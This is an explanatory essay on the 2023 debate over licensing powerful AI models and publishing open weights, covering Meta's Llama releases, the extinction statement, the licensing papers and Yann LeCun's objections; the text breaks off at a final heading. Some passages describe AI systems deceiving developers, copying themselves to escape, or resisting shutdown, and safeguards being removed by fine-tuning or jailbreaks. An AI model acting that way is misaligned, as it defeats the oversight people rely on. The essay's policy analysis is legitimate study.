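# Open-source advocates' appeals to governments against extinction-driven AI regulation in late 2023

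## The dispute over open AI models in 2023

During 2023 the United States, Britain and the European Union were all working out rules for the most capable AI models, and had to decide how to treat models that anyone can download. Prominent researchers and the heads of several AI companies had warned that AI could cause human extinction, and some of them wanted governments to license the development of powerful models. Meta and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed licensing, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a coalition brought together by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. They also asked governments not to restrict the publication of models.

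On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI. Its passage on downloadable models called for a study and recommendations, which looks like a good result for the people who had argued against restrictions. However, two of the best-known appeals came after the signing, so judging whether the lobbying worked requires knowing when each appeal was made.

### Model weights

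A language model takes in text and calculates what text should come next. The calculation depends on billions of numbers, the model's weights (a kind of parameter), which hold what the model has learned. During training, a program feeds the model a huge quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the family of models that Meta released that year, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. Meta trained that model on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using about 1.7 million hours of processor time. The result is a set of files, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without repeating the training.

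A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send in questions through a website or an API, a channel through which other software makes requests. Or it can publish them. The consequences of publishing take up several pages of NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the study that the executive order had called for. (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department.)

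Publishing a model's weights lets other people fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. This takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from nothing. A university might fine-tune a model on a language that the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A chat model refuses to help with fraud because its developer's training shaped its weights that way, and further training can change the weights to weaken or remove that refusal. Whoever does this can then share the altered model.

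The developer also cannot take the model back. A hosting site can delete the files, but NTIA points out that people who have already downloaded them can share them by other routes, including peer-to-peer networks that no single party controls. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through one such network, BitTorrent, in December 2023.

People who run a model on their own machines send no data to the developer. That is part of the appeal for a hospital or a bank, which can keep its records in-house. But the developer cannot see what people do with the model, nor can it cut off a user who misuses it.

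The safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users find wordings that get round them ("jailbreaks"), and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, which can weaken its safeguards. NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. The biggest models are somewhat easier to take down because they are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent a legal demand, whereas a small model can run on a laptop.

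### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a closed model. People could use it through OpenAI's services but could not obtain its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on dozens of exams but few details of how the company built it. It omits the model's size, the hardware, and how OpenAI assembled the training data. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for leaving these out.

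Llama 2 is an open-weight model. Meta published its weights and the code to run them, and Touvron and colleagues explained the training method at length. But they described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available online data that included nothing from Meta's own products. They did not list its contents, so outsiders could run and alter Llama 2 but could not rebuild it.

Llama 2 was also much weaker than GPT-4. Touvron and colleagues reported that the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%. On a programming test, the scores were 29.9% and 67.0%. The 2023 debate about open models that might help someone cause a catastrophe was largely about models that did not exist yet.

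Open-source AI, in the strict sense, asks for more than weights. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to supply the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The data themselves may stay private where the developer cannot share them. Some developers want a stricter rule that includes the data, though others doubt that distributing such enormous datasets is feasible, according to Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*

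None of this was settled in 2023, and both sides commonly said "open source" when they meant open weights. An appeal to protect open source could therefore cover both a student project that published all its code and data and a model that one of the world's largest companies had used millions of processor-hours to train.

Officials used yet another set of terms. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. In the executive order, a "dual-use foundation model" is one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

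### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta's first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, was meant for researchers. On 24 February, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, under a noncommercial licence. Meta would decide on access case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

The arrangement lasted about a week before someone posted LLaMA on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file that lets people download from one another. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* gives the date as 3 March. When Vice asked about the leak for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny it and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta also sent copyright complaints to get copies removed. One user's page on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but this did not affect the copies people had already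 made.

In June, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, includes the full letter. The senators complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They reported that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while ChatGPT declined the same request. But they also granted that open access helps researchers find and fix flaws, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could "further entrench incumbent tech firms". The letter thus raised both issues that were disputed through the autumn, safety and market power.

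On 18 July Meta (2023) announced Llama 2, a far more open release than its first Llama model. It was free for research and commercial use, and Meta called it open source. By then the company had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model. Meta argued that openness was also safer, because many developers could stress-test the models and fix problems as a community. Its preferred partner for the launch was Microsoft, which was also OpenAI's most important backer, so the companies were less divided commercially than in their arguments.

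Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Companies that passed the threshold later were not affected. Fortune (2023) reported the clause on the day of the release, calling it "little-noticed". The agreement also barred anyone from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve a competing language model. A use policy prohibited many other activities, including weapons development, writing malware and operating critical infrastructure.

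The Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's "open source" label because of these limits. Open-source licences may not discriminate against groups of people or fields of use, and the organisation's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* found that the Llama 2 terms did both. The objection is correct under that definition, but it does not affect Meta's claim about safety, which depends on people being able to inspect the model, not on what the licence is called. NTIA observed that developers can find rules like those in Meta's use policy hard to enforce, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to be deterred by a breach of contract.

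### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May, after the leak and before the release of Llama 2. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement drew attention because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the world's two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the press release.

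Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, the company behind the downloadable image generator Stable Diffusion, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, so its signatories were not limited to people from closed companies. The statement proposed no law and did not mention open weights, so a person could sign it and still oppose licensing.

### What licensing would require

In the policy debate, "licensing" meant requiring developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. Llama 2's licence, by contrast, is a contract between Meta and its users. Altman supported government licensing in testimony to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in May, and the two senators made it central to a proposed framework for AI law in September.

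Licensing schemes can vary widely, but in general a developer planning a model above some threshold of size or ability applies to a regulator for a licence. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, gives the regulator the results and shows that it can keep the weights secure. If the regulator grants the licence, the developer must continue to watch for misuse, report serious incidents and fix faults, and must withdraw the model if the regulator tells it to.

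The developer of a closed model can do all of this, because every request passes through its own servers. An open-weight developer can do the testing. Meta paid outside firms to attack its Llama 2 chat models before release, and it held back a 34-billion-parameter version because, according to Touvron and colleagues, it had not had time to test it sufficiently. But an open-weight developer cannot keep the weights secure and also publish them. Once they are published, it cannot monitor how people use the model, and an order to withdraw it would have about as little effect as Meta's complaints did in March.

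Another problem is that the tests measure the model as the developer built it, while a regulator worried about misuse would want to know what it can do after someone has removed the safeguards. If applicants had to show that nobody could make their models dangerous, open-weight developers might never qualify, and the licence requirement would amount to a ban even if the law did not mention open weights. Meta could meet a lighter requirement to submit test results and paperwork, though a small company perhaps could not. The effect of licensing therefore depended heavily on details that nobody had written in 2023, and advocates of open models were arguing against the strict version.

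### Calendar, May to December 2023

LeCun also made his case on social media that autumn, accusing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). The calendar lists the more formal appeals and the events around them.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Before or after the order |
|---|---|---|
| May | Altman testifies to the Senate subcommittee and supports licensing | Before |
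| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Before |
| 6 June | Hawley and Blumenthal write to Meta about the LLaMA leak | Before |
| 18 July | Meta releases Llama 2 | Before |
| September | Blumenthal and Hawley propose a licensing framework | Before |
| September | Appeal: LeCun testifies to the Senate in favour of open models | Before |
| October | Appeal: Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gives senators a written statement | Before |
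| 30 October | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | – |
| Within days of the order | Appeal: Mozilla publishes the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness | After |
| Early November | Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety | After |
| November | Appeal: investors and founders, Andreessen Horowitz among them, write to President Biden about the order | After |
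| 5 December | Appeal: Meta and IBM launch the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI | After |
| 6 December | European Union negotiators meet with an exemption for open-source AI still under debate | After |

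## The case for licensing powerful models and withholding their weights

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that the government should regulate companies like OpenAI. He proposed that a new agency require developers to get a licence and test their models before releasing them, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Altman thought the United States should act first, but that regulation would have to become global to be effective.

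In a transcript that hygonews reproduced, Altman told Senator John Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests for dangerous abilities before its developer could deploy it, and that independent experts should audit the results. One test would check whether the model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train large language models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Critics suspected that a market leader had self-interested reasons to want licences, but the idea of an agency had supporters in both parties. The law firm Pillsbury listed the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among them.

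### The senators' letter and framework

SecurityWeek reported that Blumenthal opened that hearing with a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Three weeks later, he and Hawley wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak, and their main worry was again fraud and other everyday crime.

Their letter, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) published, contains nine questions, with answers due by 15 June. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an API or on Meta's own computers instead of giving them the weights, and whether it had a policy for deciding when a model was too capable or too large to make public.

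The senators listed spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy as harms, but did not mention extinction. They admitted that people had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and phishing too, but argued that OpenAI could change ChatGPT in response, whereas criminals would always have LLaMA. They limited this judgement to the current stage of the technology. Their examples of what people had done with LLaMA were fairly mild. Some had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot on it, then taken it down after it gave false and troubling answers. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

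The senators announced their framework for AI legislation on 8 September, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit applicants. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described this as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies.

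The full text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would also let people sue AI companies for harm and impose strict conflict-of-interest rules on the oversight body's staff to prevent industry capture. It mentions neither open source nor weights. An open-weight developer could perhaps have obtained a licence by doing the testing and maintaining the required programmes. The national security passage may have been a bigger threat to open models. It called for export controls and other limits on transferring advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries, and posting weights on a public website makes them available in those countries too. The senators did not say whether they meant the limits to cover publicly posted weights.

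Hawley and Blumenthal's framework was a five-paragraph outline. The Center for AI Policy supported the plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* but pointed out that a bill would still need specific criteria for which systems required a licence.

### Abilities that developers do not expect

Two long papers supplied the reasoning that the senators' outline lacked. The first, *Frontier AI Regulation*, came out in July. In it, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a case for licensing "frontier AI", by which they meant highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think any model then in use was that dangerous. The 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they did not all endorse every claim.

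Their argument starts from the premise that it is hard to know what a new model will be able to do. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably, but particular abilities are less predictable. Researchers had seen language models improve suddenly at arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, they found that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.

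Some researchers think the sudden jumps only appear because of how tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady progress can look like a leap. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which finer measure would predict them. This is a good reply for their purposes, because a regulator has the same problem whether an ability really appears suddenly or developers merely fail to see it coming.

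### Why publication is different

The main argument against publishing the weights of the most capable models is that a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release, when it can no longer recall the weights. The developer of a closed model could still restrict or withdraw it.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) developed the point that autumn in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and shared several contributors with the July paper, including Anderljung. Seger and colleagues wrote that open release has no "undo" function. No known method reliably stops people from removing a published model's safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch. Users usually want ordinary software updates because they make a program work better, but a safety update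 to an AI model often removes an ability, and the people who most want that ability will keep the old version.

The cost of training doesn't stop such people either, because the developer has already paid it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but only 0.2 to 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt. A criminal might need only a few good answers, and so avoid the expense of running a model for millions of users.

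Advocates of open models pointed to the history of software, where making code public often helps defenders more than attackers because defenders can find and fix its flaws. Seger and colleagues accepted this for software, since attackers would probably find many bugs anyway, and a patch usually fixes the problem completely and reaches users through automatic updates. AI models are harder to repair. Developers often don't understand why a model misbehaves, their fixes tend to be partial, and they can't get them to everyone who downloaded the weights. Seger and colleagues therefore thought openness would tend to favour attackers as models became more capable, though they called the conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary from model to model.

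Withholding weights keeps a capability scarce only temporarily. Thieves can steal weights, and Anderljung and colleagues noted that other developers commonly match or improve on a new result within one or two years. Training costs also fall. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million at the time, and that an equally powerful model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. The delay is therefore useful only if society uses it to prepare, for instance by having the companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences.

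### Who pays for the harm

A company that releases a model gains customers, or goodwill and free improvements from outside developers. If someone uses the model to commit a crime, the victims suffer most of the harm. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it gives a company less reason to be careful than society would like. Seger and colleagues worried that developers left to themselves would test too little or choose friendly auditors.

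Making developers pay damages would help, but courts act after the harm, and a victim may struggle to prove that the developer caused it if a criminal misused the model. Seger and colleagues concluded that only regulation can enforce precautions before an irreversible release, and they listed licensing as one option.

Anderljung and colleagues described a possible licensing scheme in which a developer would need permission to deploy a frontier model widely. The developer might also need permission to train one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before releasing them. The group sketched four levels of assessed risk, with different treatment for each.

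| Assessed risk | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas | Close monitoring for perhaps 12 months, with limits on transferring the weights to high-risk parties |
| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but could also help someone create a dangerous pathogen | Strong safeguards, such as checks on who the users are |
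| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment, and possibly deletion |

Only the first level is clearly compatible with open weights. At the second, the developer would have to withhold the weights at least until the monitoring period ended, because once they were public, anyone, including high-risk parties, could download them.

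### Misuse and loss of control

Both papers combine the fear that people will use a capable model to do harm with the fear that the model itself will escape human control. For example, it might deceive its developers or copy itself to other computers, which Altman's proposed test would check for.

The fear of misuse leads directly to an argument for restricting weights, since a company that publishes them can no longer turn dangerous users away. The argument is stronger the more a model adds to what those users could already do. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this, writing that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm.

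The evidence for that in 2023 was limited. Seger and colleagues relied partly on Anthropic, which had tested its model Claude with biosecurity experts. Anthropic reported that language models without safeguards could help someone misuse biology in ways that internet access alone would not. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become serious within two or three years. This was a company's forecast based on its own tests, and it supports preparing for restrictions more than imposing them on the models of 2023.

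Loss of control is a much weaker reason to withhold weights. A model that can deceive its developers is dangerous even on a company's own servers, so closed models equally need the natural precautions of tests during training, tight security and perhaps a decision not to build the model. Publishing the weights could still increase the danger, because more people would run the model, some of them carelessly, and nobody could shut down every copy. But it would also let more researchers study how to control such models. Seger and colleagues called a model's ability to spread by itself "more speculative" than the other dangers, and most of their argument does not depend on it.

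A person could think human extinction from AI very unlikely and still want to keep some weights private. The Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 warned of extinction, but one definition of extreme harm that Seger and colleagues cited starts at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Models they would leave alone

Neither paper proposed licensing every developer. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome, and that licensing would be justified only for the most dangerous activities, where other rules seemed inadequate. They called open-sourcing "an important public good" because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models and hold companies to account.

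To protect small developers, they suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that would have cost roughly $100 million or more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

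Anderljung and colleagues recognised a gap in the exemption, since someone could download an exempt model and continue training it until the total computing used passed the threshold. They therefore suggested that minimal rules on publication might apply to models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth as much computing. Llama 2 would have fallen just below the lowest of these thresholds.

Seger and colleagues also said they were not claiming that existing models were too risky to publish. They wanted developers to assess each highly capable model and withhold those whose risks outweighed the benefits, "at least initially". They made no prediction about the next generation but thought it prudent to assume that it could be dangerous. Their argument depends heavily on that assumption. An advocate of open models could accept nearly everything else in the paper and reply that governments should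 wait for evidence.

### Alternatives to open release

Seger and colleagues looked for other ways to get what people value in open models, such as outside scrutiny. A developer can give auditors and researchers special access through an API, or release a series of increasingly powerful versions and watch what people do with each. It can also pay members of the public to report safety failures. OpenAI had tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed little that its own testers had not already noticed.

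Some research needs the weights themselves, especially work on what happens inside a model. Seger and colleagues replied that the techniques of 2023 could not yet handle the largest models, so keeping those models closed would do little harm to this research for the moment. For researchers who did need weights, they suggested a gated download, in which the developer gives copies only to people it has vetted. They cited the LLaMA leak as an example of how this can fail, and recommended careful vetting and, where feasible, a unique fingerprint in each copy.

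These arrangements let the developer decide who may examine its model, and it may favour friendly researchers. Seger and colleagues proposed that an independent body decide instead. They also doubted that open weights do much to spread power over AI, since few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and a company that publishes one can absorb other people's improvements into its own products. They preferred to give the public a say through regulation, citizens' assemblies and elected oversight boards. Anderljung and colleagues admitted, however, that licensing could itself concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and said governments would need powers to act against abuses of market dominance.

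## Meta and Yann LeCun: extinction warnings help a few companies take control

Yann LeCun considered the concentration of power the main danger, and far more likely than extinction, whereas Anderljung and colleagues treated it as a side effect of licensing that governments could manage. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He set up Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013 and became chief AI scientist in 2018. By autumn 2023 he was arguing that warnings about extinction, sincere or not, would lead governments to restrict open models, leaving a few companies in control of AI.

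### The July statement and the Senate testimony

Meta began with a mild, three-sentence statement of support for its "open approach to today's AI", published in July, the month it released Llama 2. The signatories endorsed open innovation as a source of scrutiny and trust, and expected everyone to benefit from "today's Llama models". The statement did not mention regulation, and because it concerned today's models, someone who feared future ones could have signed it. Almost 100 people signed, including the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and seven people from Andreessen Horowitz, among them both founders. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were therefore publicly on the same side months before the investment firm wrote to President Biden.

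On 19 September, LeCun appeared before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he named safety and access as the two main issues and offered openness as a way to address both. Outside researchers could test a published model and find its weaknesses, and businesses could build on a model they could not afford to train. Meta thought this was better than developing AI "behind closed doors by a handful of companies".

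LeCun also made an argument that suited the committee's focus on foreign threats. He claimed that if American companies published their current tools, the United States could improve its models faster than its adversaries could obtain them and build on them. This is hard to accept as it stands, because developers in China could download published weights as soon as Americans could. The United States would stay ahead only if its developers made better use of the same files, or if its companies kept some of their work private.

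In his testimony, LeCun welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. He praised the voluntary commitments on AI safety that Meta and other companies had made to the White House, and he granted that not every model should be open. The testimony doesn't mention extinction, licensing or bans, so a senator who read only this document would not have known that LeCun thought open models were in danger.

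### The exchange with Max Tegmark

LeCun was blunter outside the Senate. In an October interview with the Financial Times, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he attributed the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among leading companies, which believed that only they could develop AI safely. He called this attitude "incredibly arrogant".

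Then, on 29 October, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, challenged LeCun on X. In March, Tegmark had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing giant AI systems (The Guardian, 2023). In the October posts, which DailyAI reproduced, he asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for taking existential risk seriously. They had realised, he wrote, that the arguments of Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and others "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone".

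LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules for an industry to suit the companies already in it. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted "a ban on open AI R&D", and that if the three men's "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. The post went on for many paragraphs, and someone copied it at length into a forum thread called *Regulate Us!*.

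Some reports misstated whom LeCun had accused. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* listed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the lobbyists instead of Amodei. *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, a CNBC story carried by NBC Chicago, said LeCun accused the executives of fuelling calls for a ban, but he had aimed that charge at the scientists. The distinction between the two groups matters because LeCun's argument requires only that the scientists' warnings be useful to companies that want less competition, not that the scientists be dishonest.

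Hassabis responded on the Tuesday, telling CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He was worried about near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, people misusing AI, and whether humans could control machines more capable than themselves. He wanted to discuss regulation well before such machines existed, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". He did not call for a ban on open models, but he described misuse as a question of the proliferation of AI systems and access to them. Someone with that view will probably want some limits on publishing the weights of the most capable models.

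LeCun was inconsistent about the executives' motives. On the same Tuesday he posted that at least one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implied that others were lying. In another post from that autumn, he wrote that he knew Hassabis, at least, was sincere. That post is in a collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made the accusation of bad faith more directly, telling The Australian Financial Review that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His reply answers Ng well but doesn't address LeCun's criticism. Business Insider reported that LeCun told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently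 helping" businesses that wanted to ban open research.

### What current systems could do

LeCun based his argument on the limits of existing AI. He told the senators that language models had limited reasoning ability and that their fluency made them seem more intelligent than they were. A child quickly learns to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, but nobody had built a robot that could. In the Financial Times interview, he added that the models could not plan and did not understand the world, and that human-like AI would need several "conceptual breakthroughs". Stories in which AI wipes out humanity usually involve a system that plans far ahead and outwits people, so he thought it was much too early to base rules on them.

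This was a fair description of the models of 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues did not think those models were dangerous enough to need a licence either. They disagreed with LeCun about later models, but he conceded a good deal there, telling the Financial Times that there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in most areas. His point was therefore about timing, which is a reason to wait before making rules but doesn't show that they will never be necessary.

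LeCun still doubted in 2025 that language models would lead to human-level AI, and Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded the companies' predictions of its imminent arrival as marketing. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech at the United Nations in which LeCun said that human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years. But he said that language models had become smart in coding and mathematics, and could invent new things there, because a computer can check whether a program or a proof is correct.

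That exception is large because a model that could copy itself and escape, which Altman had wanted to test for, would need to be good with software but would not need to be able to load a dishwasher. Software is one of the fields that matter most to people who fear a loss of control, and it is where LeCun's remark about limited reasoning now looks least accurate.

### Intelligence and the desire to dominate

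LeCun also denied that a more intelligent machine would want to take over. He thought people expect it to because they have seen films like *The Terminator*. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quoted LeCun's example from the Financial Times interview that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

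This argument is a good reply to the film, but a weaker one to the usual worry among researchers, which does not depend on a machine wanting power for its own sake. More money and computing power would help a system pursue almost any goal, and being switched off would stop it. A system might therefore resist control to achieve its goal, even a harmless one. DailyAI mentioned experiments in which AI systems sought resources and took steps to prevent a shutdown, but it did not identify the experiments, so they add little evidence here.

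In his post to Tegmark, LeCun proposed to make AI safe and controllable by building systems driven by objectives that people choose and that include guardrails. The language models of 2023 did not work this way, and he thought their faults were a poor guide to future AI. Elsewhere he described alignment, the task of making AI do what people intend, as gradual refinement, with customers and regulators pressing developers to get rid of systems that behaved badly.

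LeCun's opponents doubt that anyone knows how to write such objectives. An instruction can have consequences that its author did not foresee, and a very capable system may find them before a person does. Hassabis raised the related problem of making sure that AI systems stick to the goals people give them. LeCun expected engineers to solve this as they have solved other problems. He may be right, but the post only describes a plan for a safe system and gives no evidence from a working one.

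If a system with LeCun's guardrails were released with open weights, users could presumably remove the guardrails, as they can with the safeguards on an open-weight chat model. The design would then protect people only from unmodified copies.

Some people do want to dominate or rob others, and they could use AI to do it. LeCun replied that AI also helps defenders, for instance by finding security flaws so that programmers can fix them. On biological weapons, he wrote that a language model might save someone a little time compared with a search engine, but that the person would still need to know how to do the laboratory work. Researchers can test how much a model adds to existing tools without settling any question about machines' desires.

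### Whether the warnings led to calls for bans

LeCun had some evidence that people who warned of extinction also wanted limits on open models. The Guardian reported in September that Tegmark was urging governments to act on open models. On 31 October, Hinton posted sarcastically that we should open-source nuclear weapons too, to make them safer.

But "a ban on open AI R&D" went well beyond the main proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal's framework did not mention open source, and even Seger and colleagues did not claim that existing models were too risky to publish. LeCun named no bill in his post. His fear had some basis, since a strict enough licence would have effectively banned the most capable open models. But he presented a possible result of badly designed rules as something companies were already lobbying for.

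Extinction was probably also not the argument that moved politicians. The two senators had complained to Meta about fraud, malware and harassment. Ng spoke to officials in November and described their views in the newsletter piece *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023). Few of the senior American officials he met thought extinction was a realistic risk, and the subject tended to produce "eye-rolls". They were more worried about disinformation, and one group feared that rival countries would use open models for military or economic gain. He found more concern about extinction in the European Union.

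These are one man's impressions of private conversations, but he was a committed opponent of restrictions, and they are hard to reconcile with his own claim that lobbyists were using fear of extinction as a weapon. If he understood the officials correctly, they would have had reasons to restrict open models even if Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark had never warned about extinction.

LeCun added, without citing a survey, that the vast majority of academics favoured open research and that very few believed the "doomsday scenarios". The warnings could still be true even if some companies found them useful, so he needed his separate arguments about what AI can do and what it would want.

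### Control over what people read

LeCun also expected AI systems to become the place where people go for information, and a "repository of all human knowledge and culture". Whoever trained them would decide which languages they handled well and whose opinions they reflected. He wanted people all over the world to contribute to such systems, as they do to Wikipedia, and thought few would bother unless the systems were open. He wrote that he lay awake at night worrying that if governments regulated open-source AI "out of existence", a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet".

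The worry is reasonable, and more concrete than most forecasts in the debate. A small country whose citizens ask a foreign company's chatbot about history or politics has little say in the answers. With an open model, a university or ministry can at least add its own language and materials. By 2026 LeCun thought the predicted change was largely under way, because people were asking AI assistants instead of going to primary sources.

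LeCun was less convincing when he called the outcome inevitable. Meta is itself a West Coast company. It did not list the data it chose for Llama 2, and it had no obligation to publish the next model. Limits based on the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested would have applied only to models much larger than Llama 2. Governments could also use competition law against a company that became too dominant, or pay for public models. A ban in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, and LeCun himself wrote that China was not far behind, with or without open-source AI.

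LeCun's prediction that a few companies would take control does not depend on his doubts about extinction. If governments banned open models, companies with closed models would gain the same power whether or not AI could kill everyone. Judging from LeCun's account of another exchange between them, Tegmark also considered existential risk and open source separate questions.

The doubts affect what governments should do. Suppose a minister believes that AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe and that limits on open models would halve it. The minister might accept a market of three or four companies in exchange for that reduction. Another minister, who puts the chance near zero, would see only the loss of competition. LeCun needed his claims about weak systems and harmless intelligence to persuade people of the second view, and even then he would have had to answer the argument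 about misuse.

### Regulating applications instead of models

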